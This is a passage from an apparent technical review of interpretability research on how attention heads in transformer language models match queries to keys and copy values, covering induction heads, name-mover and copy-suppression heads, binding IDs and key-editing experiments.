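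Restoring the query had almost no effect, but that control was easy to pass because a disruption at B's position in the layer just before the attention layer can't have reached the query at the final A.

These results are strong evidence that information about the previous token acts through the key. But all seven models are hybrids, and the restorations covered an attention layer's keys, not those of a single head. Restoring the correct key also doesn't test whether attention would move with that key if it were paired with a different value.

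### Redirection by editing keys

Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing redirection in a four-layer model with about 150,000 parameters. The model had learned to respond to an adjective with the label that followed it earlier in the prompt. They then retrained only the embeddings of 16 adjectives, so that a query such as "pleasant" would retrieve the label after another word in the same category, such as "wonderful". Accuracy on these category matches rose from 36.1% to 100%.

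Moving activations from the retrained model into the original one showed what had changed. The new keys alone gave 50.6% accuracy, the new queries alone 62.0%, and both together 100%. The new values left accuracy at 36.1%, which is unsurprising because the retraining had not changed the labels' embeddings. Matching therefore depended on compatible queries and keys.

The looser matching also created competition. In a prompt with 16 adjective-label pairs, the exact query word appeared once, and the other 15 adjectives came from the same category but had a different label. Accuracy was only 20.8%, compared with 100% when the other adjectives came from a different category. Cheng and colleagues then exchanged the vectors of those 15 competing entries between the two kinds of prompt:

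| Prompt | Vectors inserted for the 15 other entries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | None | 20.8% |
| Same category | Keys from a different category | 100.0% |
| Same category | Values from a different category | 21.0% |
| Different category | Keys from the same category | 21.1% |
| Different category | Values from the same category | 100.0% |

When the competing keys were inserted into a prompt that the model had answered correctly, the model gave the competitors' shared label in 78.5% of cases. This is redirection because the key edit produced a specific wrong answer while the query and values stayed the same.

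With a single competing entry, accuracy was still 79.8%. Fifteen entries with the same label can together outweigh the right one even if each gets less attention, so this result does not mean that any one competitor got more attention than the exact match.

### Keys that need wider context

In "Anna chose Oslo, Ben chose Rome, Anna chose", both cities follow "chose", so a key that contains only the previous token can't distinguish them. The key at "Oslo" also needs to contain "Anna".

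Cheng and colleagues tested this with a small model in which one local layer prepared the keys and one attention layer read them. Each prompt had four entries, which combined two names with two word categories. When the name was two tokens before the value, accuracy was 49.2% if the local layer reached back one token and 100% if it reached back two. When the name was three tokens before the value, accuracy was 49.3% with a local layer that reached back two tokens.

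Their proof predicts accuracy near 50%. If two prompts differ only in which name goes with which value, and the names are out of the local layer's reach, the attention layer gets identical keys, values and queries in both prompts. The model must then give the same answer to both, but the right answers differ, so it can be correct on at most one.

They also worked out how an ideal key would resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a matching name and a matching category each add $\beta$ to the score. The right entry scores $2\beta$, two entries score $\beta$, and the last scores 0, so the right entry gets a weight of

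$$\frac{e^{2\beta}}{e^{2\beta}+2e^{\beta}+1}$$

This is 0.776 when $\beta = 2$ and 0.964 when $\beta = 4$. A single attention head could therefore use both parts of the key in one lookup.

Cutting the link that carried the name to the value's position reduced accuracy from 100% to about 50%, and most wrong answers were other entries in the right category. Cutting the link from the previous word reduced accuracy to a similar level, but most wrong answers came from the other category. With the name's link cut, restoring the key brought accuracy back to 100%, while restoring the value left it near 50%.

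The distance limit also appeared in a hybrid trained on ordinary text. It had three local layers before its first attention layer, each reaching one token back, so a key in that attention layer could contain information from no further back than three tokens before the value. Changing the token three places before the value had a combined effect of 0.84 logits across those local layers, while changing the token four places before it had no effect.

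If a key contains several earlier tokens, swapping only the token immediately before each value exchanges only part of the key, so attention might split between the two entries even in a head that performs lookup.

### High recall without the induction route

A model can also do well on an induction task without using an induction head. Cheng and colleagues built small models with one recurrent memory layer followed by one attention layer, and varied how long the memory lasted and how strongly the model read from it. They counted a response as correct if the model ranked B above D, so chance accuracy was 50%.

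| Memory | Accuracy | Effect of disrupting carrying | Effect of patching the memory layer at the final A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 93.0% | 7.07 logits | 0.00 logits |
| Strong | 97.7% | 0.00 logits | 24.67 logits |

Both models usually recalled the right token, but only the one with weak memory depended on copying A to B's position, where the attention layer could match it. In the model with strong memory, the recurrent layer retrieved B on its own. The weak memory kept half of its contents at each step, so almost nothing remained after 50 tokens, while the strong memory kept 99% at each step and would still have about 60% by then.

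Editing the attention layer's keys in the strong-memory model would probably leave the answer unchanged. That would rule out the induction route, but not lookup elsewhere in the model. The recurrent layer's output at position *t* includes the sum

$$g\sum_{j<t}\gamma^{\,t-j}\,b_j\,(q_t^{T}k_j)\,v_j$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of the memory kept at each step, *g* is the strength of the readout, and $b_j$ controls how much the layer stores at position *j*. Each stored value is weighted by how well its key matches the query, as in attention but without the softmax. Key and value edits inside the recurrent layer would be needed to find out whether the model was using this sum as a lookup.

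## Name-mover heads and other copying heads

An experimenter can edit the token an induction head matches separately from the next token, which it copies, but a name-mover head reads and copies the same token. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it attends to "Mary" and raises the logit of "Mary", so the name is both the key item and the value item. Replacing "Mary" with "Anna" will usually make GPT-2 small answer "Anna". But this edit changes the key and value vectors together, and the answer would be the same if the head read whichever name came first.

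There are three ways to separate the two. First, an experimenter can change only the query and see whether attention moves between the names. Second, they can pass a name directly through the head's output-value part, which tests what the head writes regardless of where it attends. Third, they can take the head's keys from a prompt with the two names exchanged and keep its original query and values. Wang and colleagues did the first two for GPT-2 small, but not the third.

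### How the circuit finds Mary

The task is to name the person who isn't doing the giving. In the account of Wang and colleagues, 26 heads do most of the work, and the main route has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared. Induction heads contribute the same information by attending to the token after the first "John".
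2. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and bring this information to the end of the sentence.
3. The name movers compute their queries at "to" from the updated state, attend to "Mary" more than to "John", and copy "Mary".

In "mango=wood, pear=glass, mango=", the query contains the key item that the head should find, but here it mainly contains what the head should avoid. The head could still be matching by content, if a query containing "John" gives low scores to keys containing "John".

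When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the second mention of John, GPT-2 small gave the wrong answer, "John", a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. The model therefore relies on detecting the repeated name, although this edit can't show which heads it affected.

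Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching, replacing each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The three heads that supported the right answer most strongly were L9H6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero), L9H9 and L10H0. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name.

### The copy score

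The copy score tests only the output side of a head. Wang and colleagues took the residual state at a name's position just after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's combined output-value matrix. The result is what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name. They then converted this result to logits. The copy score is the proportion of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

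The copy score ignores attention, unlike the prefix-matching score, so a head could score perfectly without ever attending to a name in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared attention with output on 500 sentences. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

Together, these results make the outcome of a value swap fairly predictable. If the value vector at "Mary" were replaced with the one from "John", a name mover would almost certainly write "John". But the copy score uses an early state, and by layer 9 the state at "Mary" may contain more than the name.

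### Patching the queries

Wang and colleagues studied the name movers' queries and set the keys and values aside. They reasoned that the key at "Mary" probably contained little task-specific information, and the values appeared to copy the input. Their reasoning about the key is plausible, because the model computes it before reaching the second "John", so it can't contain the fact that Mary is the answer. But a lookup only needs the key to identify the entry, and the name or its position could do that.

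They patched each earlier head's output into only the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the inhibition heads, had a clear effect. These heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". With all four patched, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John", even though the names, keys and values were unchanged.

The query controls the choice between the names. However, the donor sentences contained unrelated names and no repeated name, so the patch mostly removed information, whereas redirecting the head requires a donor that supplies a different target.

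### Separating the name from its position

The inhibition heads could change where the name movers attend in two ways. A *token signal* contains the name "John" and lowers attention to that name wherever it appears. A *position signal* contains the location of the first "John" and lowers attention to that location, whatever name is there. Both signals favour "Mary" over "John" in the original sentence.

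To separate them, Wang and colleagues took the inhibition heads' outputs from donor sentences in which the repeated name, its first position, or both were changed, and always inserted those outputs into the original kind of sentence. The table gives an example of each type of donor and the average logit difference in favour of "Mary".

| Donor names, in order | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Logit difference |
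|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | John | Second name | 3.55 |
| Anna, Tom, Tom | Tom, who is absent | Second name | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Mary | Second name | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | John | First name | −0.99 |
| Tom, Anna, Tom | Tom, who is absent | First name | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Mary | First name | −3.16 |

The last row clearly shows redirection. When both signals were inverted, the name movers attended to the first "John" and copied it, and the model predicted "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary" over "John".

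When the signals conflict, position wins. In the fourth row, the heads receive the correct name to avoid and the wrong place, and the model chooses "John" anyway. The third row has the correct place and the wrong name, and the model still chooses "Mary", though by about half the original margin. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

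where each *S* is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. These coefficients describe the whole model, not one head, because every later head could respond to the patch.

The position signal may encode how far back the first mention of John is from the second. It doesn't seem to record an absolute position, since taking the inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with longer openings, but the same distance between the two mentions, left the logit difference at 3.57, compared with 3.56 before. Wang and colleagues traced the signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position signal in those heads' outputs reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads did. Changing only the names had less than 8% of that effect.

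### What a key swap would add

The position signal weakens the claim that name movers perform lookup by content, because a head that only followed a position pointer could attend to "Mary" just as strongly and get the same copy score. The clearest match by content in this circuit seems to come earlier, when duplicate-token heads connect the second "John" to the first. The output of these heads includes a location that the name movers depend on heavily. This location signal is much like the position pointers that some models use to retrieve bound entities.

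To see what a key-only edit could establish, suppose a name mover gives both names the same basic score, subtracts *a* if the key contains "John", and subtracts *b* if the key carries the mark of John's original place. An experimenter then exchanges the keys at "Mary" and the first "John", leaving the query and the values alone. Ignoring the second "John", the head would copy:

| Exchanged in the keys | Content only (*b* = 0) | Position only (*a* = 0) | Both, with *b* larger |
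|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Names | John | Mary | Mary |
| Names and position marks | John | John | John |

Swapping complete key vectors within one sentence would redirect all three kinds of head, because the position information would move too. Taking the keys from "When John and Mary went to the store" would leave most of the position information in place, so this swap would be closer to the middle row. Since position had the larger effect in the signal experiment, the swap would probably weaken the preference for "Mary" without switching it to "John". That result would still be compatible with some matching by content.

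Wang and colleagues patched keys elsewhere in the circuit, but they did not swap two name-mover keys while holding the query and values fixed. Patching two previous-token heads into the induction heads' keys, at the token after the first "John", lowered the logit difference, as the induction account predicts. Other patches showed that some heads also act through the inhibition heads' keys.

One name mover, L10H0, may also have more information in its query than the exclusion account suggests. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) represented the activations in this circuit as sums of directions for the two names and their order. They found that L10H0's queries contain the name of the indirect object (Mary), the name of the subject (John), and which came first. "Mary" probably comes from the two name movers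 in layer 9, which have already copied her name to the end of the sentence. L10H0 could then find "Mary" by direct matching, but its query would already contain part of the answer.

### Backup and negative name movers

Even a successful key swap might have little effect on the answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads started contributing more. They selected eight of these as backup name movers. Four of the eight behaved much like the original three, and two others attended equally to both names and copied both. The researchers suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, had encouraged this redundancy, but they did not test this.

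Two more heads, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to names and lower their logits. When the researchers computed the copy score with the sign of the output-value matrix reversed, these negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. After the name movers were removed, the two heads had a weaker effect against "Mary", and L10H7's effect switched to favouring that name.

If a key swap made the layer 9 name movers copy "John", the negative heads might respond by lowering the logit for "John", which would hide some of the redirection.

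### The same heads in a different task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar name-mover circuit in GPT-2 medium and then looked for it in a task about coloured objects. After one solved example, a prompt might list "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and ask for the colour of the pencil. When they took the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were shared. A task about choosing a later year overlapped less, with only 4 of its 18 important components also in the coloured-objects circuit.

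This task separates the key item, "pencil", from the value item, "blue". But "blue" comes before "pencil", so a mover head can't have found "blue" by matching "pencil" at that position. The same is true of the dictionaries that put the value first. Earlier heads attend from the second "pencil" to the first, or to the token after it, and could pass on either a location or the colour itself. The mover heads' queries could therefore contain either one.

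The information reaches those queries through a group of heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers. These heads attend to the object named in the question. Blocking their attention to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to the one-in-three chance of guessing the right colour. Blocking the attention of random heads in the same way gave 49.9%.

Merullo and colleagues also used the model's inhibition heads to redirect the movers. In the coloured-objects task, these heads spread their attention over several colours and provided little useful signal. When they forced three of the inhibition heads and a negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Editing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the original circuit. This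 is good evidence that changing an upstream signal can steer the movers in a second task, but not that the model could solve the task by itself, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to make the edit.

In the larger model, the negative mover attended to the second mention of the subject in the sentences about names and lowered the model's score for that name, which helped the model choose the right answer. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the negative heads usually work against the right answer.

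Merullo and colleagues patched into the keys of mover heads in a third task, with prompts such as "The capital of France is". Patching the values at the country's position had the largest effect, ahead of patching the keys or queries. However, each prompt contained only one country, so there was no second entry for a head to select after a key edit.

### Reading name copying from the weights

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) extended the idea behind the copy score to every head in a model, using only the weights. For each name, they calculated which token each head's output-value matrix would promote most. A head's score is the proportion of names for which this token is the name itself, and they counted any head scoring above 15% as copying names.

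In GPT-2 small, the method recovered all three name movers and, with the sign reversed, both negative ones. It also found 21 other name-copying heads, only six of which were known backups. So some heads that can copy names are not part of the circuit for Mary and John. One of these, L8H11, scored 0.88 from its weights. When Elhelo and Geva ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promoted that name in only 23% of cases. This rose to 92% after two examples of repeating a name. They attribute such changes to how much the head attends to the name in each context.

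Removing heads confirmed that the name-copying scores identify heads that matter for repeating names. In Pythia 12B, zeroing the 150 heads with the highest scores reduced accuracy at repeating a name from 100% to 24%. Zeroing randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 100%, and performance on control tasks hardly changed. Elhelo and Geva did not analyse the query-key matrices, so their results support the copying part of the lookup account but do not test the matching part.

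### Copying entity names in late layers

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies copying in Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 36 layers, using simple prompts that give a person's name and then ask for it. In one experiment, the last position could read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name with windows in its first half, but it did with some in its second half. Two groups of layers contributed most to copying, one around layer 20 and one near the end. Blocking attention to the name in those groups also impaired copying the most.

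The last position needed information from other tokens in the prompt to reproduce the name reliably. When He and colleagues stopped the other tokens from attending to the name but let the last position read it directly, the model gave a different name for the same person almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". So a head's value vector may identify a person without being enough to reproduce the exact word in the prompt, which is a looser kind of copying than the copy score measures.

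In two of the five prompt formats, the same intervention often produced a wrong name or no name, and the last position attended much less to the correct name. Restoring the original attention to that name fixed almost all of these errors. The drop in attention must have come from a different query at the last position or from different keys at the tokens competing for attention, because later tokens can't change the key or value at an earlier position.

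The other tokens usually did not store the name. Almost all answers were wrong when He and colleagues instead prevented the last position from reading the name. A closely related description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", sometimes let the model recover the name, while "a human" made little difference.

These edits covered all the heads in a layer, and each prompt contained only one person's name. They show where the copying happens and that context affects it, but they don't test whether a particular head would follow a key to a different name.

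### Copy suppression

The negative name mover L10H7 provides better evidence of matching by content. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this head on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small tend to predict another "love". L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely. The head's query contains a prediction, and the key it matches contains a word already in the text.

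McDougall and colleagues tested the output side by calculating what the head would output if it attended only to a given token. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. Most of the exceptions they list are function words such as "of" and "the". In real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on an earlier token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

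To test matching, they gave the head a query made from the direction that raises one token's logit. They compared it with keys made from every token's state after the first MLP, before any context could affect it. In 95.72% of cases, the best-matching key came from the same token. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that only matched similar vectors might also pass this test. As a control, they replaced the query with one made from the token's state after the first MLP. Tokens then matched themselves much less well, so the head seems to connect the prediction of a word with its presence in the text.

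Name movers did not match tokens in this way. For the best combination of query and key that McDougall and colleagues tried, the matching token had a median rank of 561 out of roughly 50,000, which is much better than chance but far from first. This fits the idea that name movers rely on exclusion and position, although the test used artificial queries.

The evidence from real activations is less clear. In one test, McDougall and colleagues restricted the input to L10H7's keys to the part that identifies the token. They examined the 5% of predictions where the head was most useful and, for each, the two tokens it attended to most. Its attention to those tokens averaged 0.21, and the restriction reduced it by a median of 0.09. When they instead used a later state that still contained no information from other words, the reduction was 0.06. The token's identity therefore accounts for much of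 the match, but other information in the key also matters.

Restricting the query to the direction that predicts the token also reduced attention in many cases. Recomputing all the head's attention from such queries preserved only 25% of its effect on the model's output probabilities. Allowing for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitting a correction for each token raised the share to 61%.

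Edits to the query give more direct evidence of matching. On the sentences about Mary and John, L10H7 normally attends to "Mary", the name that the name movers have just predicted. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to its input with one from a sentence about unrelated names. The gap between attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" shrank to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. Attention to "Mary" also rose as they added more of L9H9's output to the negative heads' queries. Adding only the part that predicts "Mary" had the same kind of effect, so the heads respond to the predicted name itself. In another analysis, the rest of the name movers' output was slightly more important than this part, and its content is unknown.

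To estimate how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else from the head's direct effect on the output. They kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens with the highest predicted probability of coming next, and only the part that lowered each token's own logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. The same procedure preserved much of the effect of many other heads, but L10H7 had the highest score.

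Copy suppression also partly explains why the model compensates when the name movers are removed. Without them, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to that name less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to this. The backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending more to a name when the name movers no longer predict it.

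L10H7 fits the lookup account's matching prediction fairly well but reverses its copying prediction, since it subtracts the matched token instead of returning it. A key swap should therefore change which token it suppresses. Swapping the keys for "fair" and "love" while the query still predicts "love" should make the head attend to "fair" and lower the logit of "fair". McDougall and colleagues removed information from the keys but did not swap them, so this prediction remains untested.

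## Whether heads match by content, by position or by binding label

Name movers in GPT-2 small rely mainly on a position signal and partly on a name. Heads that retrieve paired items could rely on either, or on something else. In "mango=wood, pear=glass, mango=", the key at "wood" might contain the word "mango", so that the head matches by content. It might contain a position signal for the first pair, which earlier layers have also passed to the query. Or it might contain an arbitrary label that the model attached to both "mango" and "wood" when it read them as a pair. As with name movers, swapping the whole keys at "wood" and "glass" moves all of this information, so the expected answer is "glass" in every case.

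Row marks and tags are especially easy to confuse. A pointer to the first row returns whatever is in that row, while a tag stays with its items even if an experimenter moves their states elsewhere. But a model could number its tags in order of mention. The first pair's tag would then amount to the number one, and an experimenter couldn't distinguish it from a row mark using an ordinary prompt.

### Binding labels

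Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models use such tags, which they call binding IDs. On their account, a model that reads that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's gives label 0 to Alice and France, and label 1 to Bob and Thailand. The state at each word is then a sum of two parts:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here *e* is an entity such as "Alice", *a* is an attribute such as "France", and *k* is the label. The *f* terms depend only on the word and the *b* terms only on the label. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the attribute with the same *k* as Alice. The entity's version of a label, $b_E(k)$, can differ from the attribute's version, $b_A(k)$. A head that matched them would need query and key matrices that map the two versions to aligned vectors.

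Feng and Steinhardt tested two consequences in LLaMA-30b. The first is that the state at a country's name should work in any prompt where that country has the same binding label. When they replaced the first country's state with one from an unrelated prompt, the model answered with the new country for the first person and gave its usual answer for the second.

The second is that a state's location shouldn't matter. Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotations in the position encoding so that the two people's states appeared to have exchanged places, and the model's predictions hardly changed. If the model had linked people to countries by their distance in the text, its answers should have reversed. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country appeared later, no matter which person the question named. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards recent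 text.

Labels can also be exchanged without exchanging words. Over 500 samples with varying names, subtracting the average state at the first person from the average state at the second leaves roughly $b_E(1)-b_E(0)$, because the names average out. Adding this difference to the first person's state and subtracting it from the second's exchanges their labels. This method produced the swaps that reversed the answers when applied to people or countries alone and cancelled out when applied to both. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher, so the effect depended on the direction of the edit and not just its size.

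The labels behave like points in a continuous space. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original labels with mixtures of known labels in different proportions. Accuracy was close to 50% when the labels on the two pairs were similar and high when they were far apart. A head that compared these labels would probably give some attention to an entry with a similar label, just as a head that compares words may attend to a similar word. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that certain heads make this comparison, but they did not look for those heads.

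Labels estimated on one task often worked on another. On a task with three people and three countries, labels estimated from that same task gave 88% accuracy, where chance was 33%. Labels from prompts that listed all the people before all the countries gave 87%, labels from prompts about favourite foods gave 80%, and labels from prompts about coloured shapes gave 71%. The labels therefore can't depend much on the particular words or sentence structure.

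Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which a model did not use binding labels. They gave Tulu-13b two lettered options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then replaced the states at the end of each option word with those from a prompt where the letters were swapped. This almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter. The words and their order were the same in both prompts, so their binding labels should have been too, and the copied states must have contained the letters themselves. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

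All of these edits changed a word's state at every layer, so they affected the keys and values of many heads at once. They are good evidence that labels link the items, but they don't identify the heads that match the labels. Moving the states doesn't rule out that the labels are just order numbers, because the second item's state would still contain "second" after the move.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

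Prakash and colleagues concluded that the labels in their stories are order numbers. In what they call a *lookback*, a head matches a *pointer* at the end of the prompt to an *address* beside the drink and retrieves the *payload* stored with that address. The pointer forms the head's query vector, the address forms its key vector, and the payload passes through its value vector. The pointer and the address need not be identical, as long as the head's query and key matrices give them a large dot product.

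"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" reports two lookbacks in a row when a model answers a question about a character's beliefs. For example, the question might ask what Carla believes a cup contains after Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills the cup with coffee.

| Lookback | Pointer at the end of the prompt | Address at "coffee" | Payload at "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Order marks for Carla and the cup | The same order marks | The drink's own order mark |
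| Answer | The drink's order mark | The same order mark | The word "coffee" |

The binding lookback returns a mark, which the answer lookback then uses to find the word. Swapping only the drink words would therefore leave the binding lookback's output unchanged. The same reasoning explains why, in Gandikota and colleagues' vision-language model, replacing values had so little effect on the heads that passed on a panel's location.

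Prakash and colleagues tested the binding lookback by patching the states at the two drinks so that the drinks exchanged addresses and order marks. Between layers 33 and 38 of Llama-3-70B, this switched the answer to the other drink. Patching the pointer for the answer lookback made the model answer "beer" when that was not the correct answer for either the donor story or the recipient story.

These experiments replaced whole residual states, or parts of them, so they don't show which heads do the matching. Each story also has only two characters and two drinks, so an order mark is both a label and a row number, and a model needs only "first" and "second" to get every answer right.

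### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Longer lists separate these possibilities better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20 entries and distinguished three ways a model could find the answer:

- The *positional* mechanism uses the number of the row that contains the queried item.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the queried item itself, as in lookup by content.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that originates at the answer and leads back to it.

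To tell the mechanisms apart, they built pairs of prompts in which each mechanism leads to a different answer. In one example, the recipient is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. The donor is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Ann. They took the donor's state at the last position, just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the recipient.

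| Mechanism | What the donor's state contains | Answer in the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Row 2 | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | Nothing relevant | tea |

Some questions need the reflexive mechanism. To answer "Who loves pie?", a head has to find "Ann", but the state at "Ann" can't contain "pie" because that word comes later, as in the dictionaries that put the value first. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the model copies a pointer from "Ann" to the "pie" that follows. When the question mentions "pie" again, the model retrieves the pointer and passes it to the end of the prompt, where a later head uses it to find "Ann". Their test with "cod", the answer that the recipient prompt didn't contain, showed that this pointer is different from the answer itself.

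In Gemma-2-2b with 20 entries, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the donor's state pointed to the first or last row. When the state pointed to a middle row, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby rows, so the positional signal seemed to be approximate. The other mechanisms contributed more where this signal was imprecise. The model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism if the answer came last in its entry, and mostly on the reflexive mechanism if it came first. If the answer was in the middle of a three-item entry, both contributed.

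They summarised this behaviour in a formula for the score of the answer in row *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the rows that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve centred on the positional row, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the row. The other terms each add a fixed amount to one row.

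They fitted the formula to the model's average predictions and tested it on held-out combinations of rows. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the full formula scored 0.95. A version that put all the probability on the positional row scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 from spreading it evenly over all rows. Removing the lexical term reduced the score from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last in its entry, and removing the reflexive term reduced it from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer came first.

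The effect of a key swap depends on the length of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the list from 3 to 20 entries and found that the positional mechanism became less reliable for middle entries as the list grew. In a list of two or three entries, a model can find the answer by position, so swapping the key items without changing the information about each entry's position might have little effect. The same swap in the middle of a longer list would be more likely to change the answer.

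Some of their other edits come closer to a key swap. The recipient prompt was "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q", with a question about the ball, so the right answer was Q. To exchange the row marks, they took the states at the two box letters from a prompt with the two clauses in reverse order and put each one back at the same letter. The state at A then had the mark for row 2 but was still paired with the pen. To exchange the paired items instead, they took the states from "The ball is in box A and the pen is in box Q", so the state at A kept its row mark but was paired with the ball. The positional mechanism predicts that the answer switches to A only after the first edit, and the lexical mechanism predicts that it switches only after the second.

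Both edits redirected answers when made in layers 12 to 19, and how often they did so varied by row much as it did with patches at the last position. The states at the box letters therefore contain both row marks and paired items, and the model uses both. These edits changed the whole state at each letter, so they also affected queries and values, but the letter itself stayed the same.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested where the query gets its information. When the answer came second in its entry, they blocked the queried word in the question, at every layer, from attending to any of the earlier items, and accuracy was still 90%. The queried word could hardly have received information about its row, so its identity was probably enough in most cases, as lookup by content predicts. When the answer came first, blocking the queried word from attending to its earlier mention and the following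 token in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. This fits the reflexive mechanism, in which the question has to get the pointer from the earlier mention.

The same pattern of three mechanisms appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put unrelated sentences between the entries, the lexical mechanism weakened as the added text approached 10,000 tokens, while positional answers and near misses became slightly more common.

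### Adding labels to queries and keys

None of these experiments edited the queries or keys of particular heads. Oh and Demberg (2026) did so in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, using a task where the pairings of items and boxes change. A typical prompt puts a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then gives an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R. The model must then name the item in Box R, which is now the sock.

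Oh and Demberg found evidence that the model keeps its original entries for the boxes and adjusts the lookup when the question comes, rather than rewriting the entries as soon as it reads the swap instruction. Information about the sock moved directly from its first mention to the end of the prompt, without passing through the updated box. Patching the state at the end of the prompt also had a stronger effect than patching the state at the end of the swap instruction. On this account, the model looks up Box R by changing the box's label from the first pair's to the second pair's, then finds the sock where the prompt first mentioned it.

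Oh and Demberg used path patching to select 38 of the 672 heads in Gemma-2 9B. With only these heads active, accuracy was 89%, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group within the 38 appeared to determine which entry was read. When this group was given the attention weights from a donor prompt that listed Boxes R and S in the opposite order, the logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. When the donor prompt had the same layout but different objects, the logit of the donor's answer rose by only 0.26. The group's attention therefore determined where to read from and did not carry over the donor's object.

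They then edited this group's queries and keys. To find the directions for each label, they ran 100 prompts with random boxes and objects. They averaged each head's query vectors at the final colon over the prompts whose answer had label *k*, which gave $\mu^Q(k)$. They averaged its key vectors at the box and object with label *k* in the same way, which gave $\mu^K(k)$. The shift from label *i* to label *j* is the difference between two averages:

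$$\Delta^Q(i\to j)=\mu^Q(j)-\mu^Q(i),\qquad \Delta^K(i\to j)=\mu^K(j)-\mu^K(i)$$

For a prompt whose answer had label *i*, the query edit added $\Delta^Q(i\to j)$ to the query. The key edit added $\Delta^K(i\to j)$ to the keys of entry *i* and $\Delta^K(j\to i)$ to the keys of entry *j*, swapping their labels. Neither edit changed the values. The table gives the results for Gemma-2 9B, averaged over 300 prompts.

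| Edit | Attention shift | Answer shift (logits) | Most-attended entry switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 6% |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 47% |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 31% |
| Keys of boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 | 42% |
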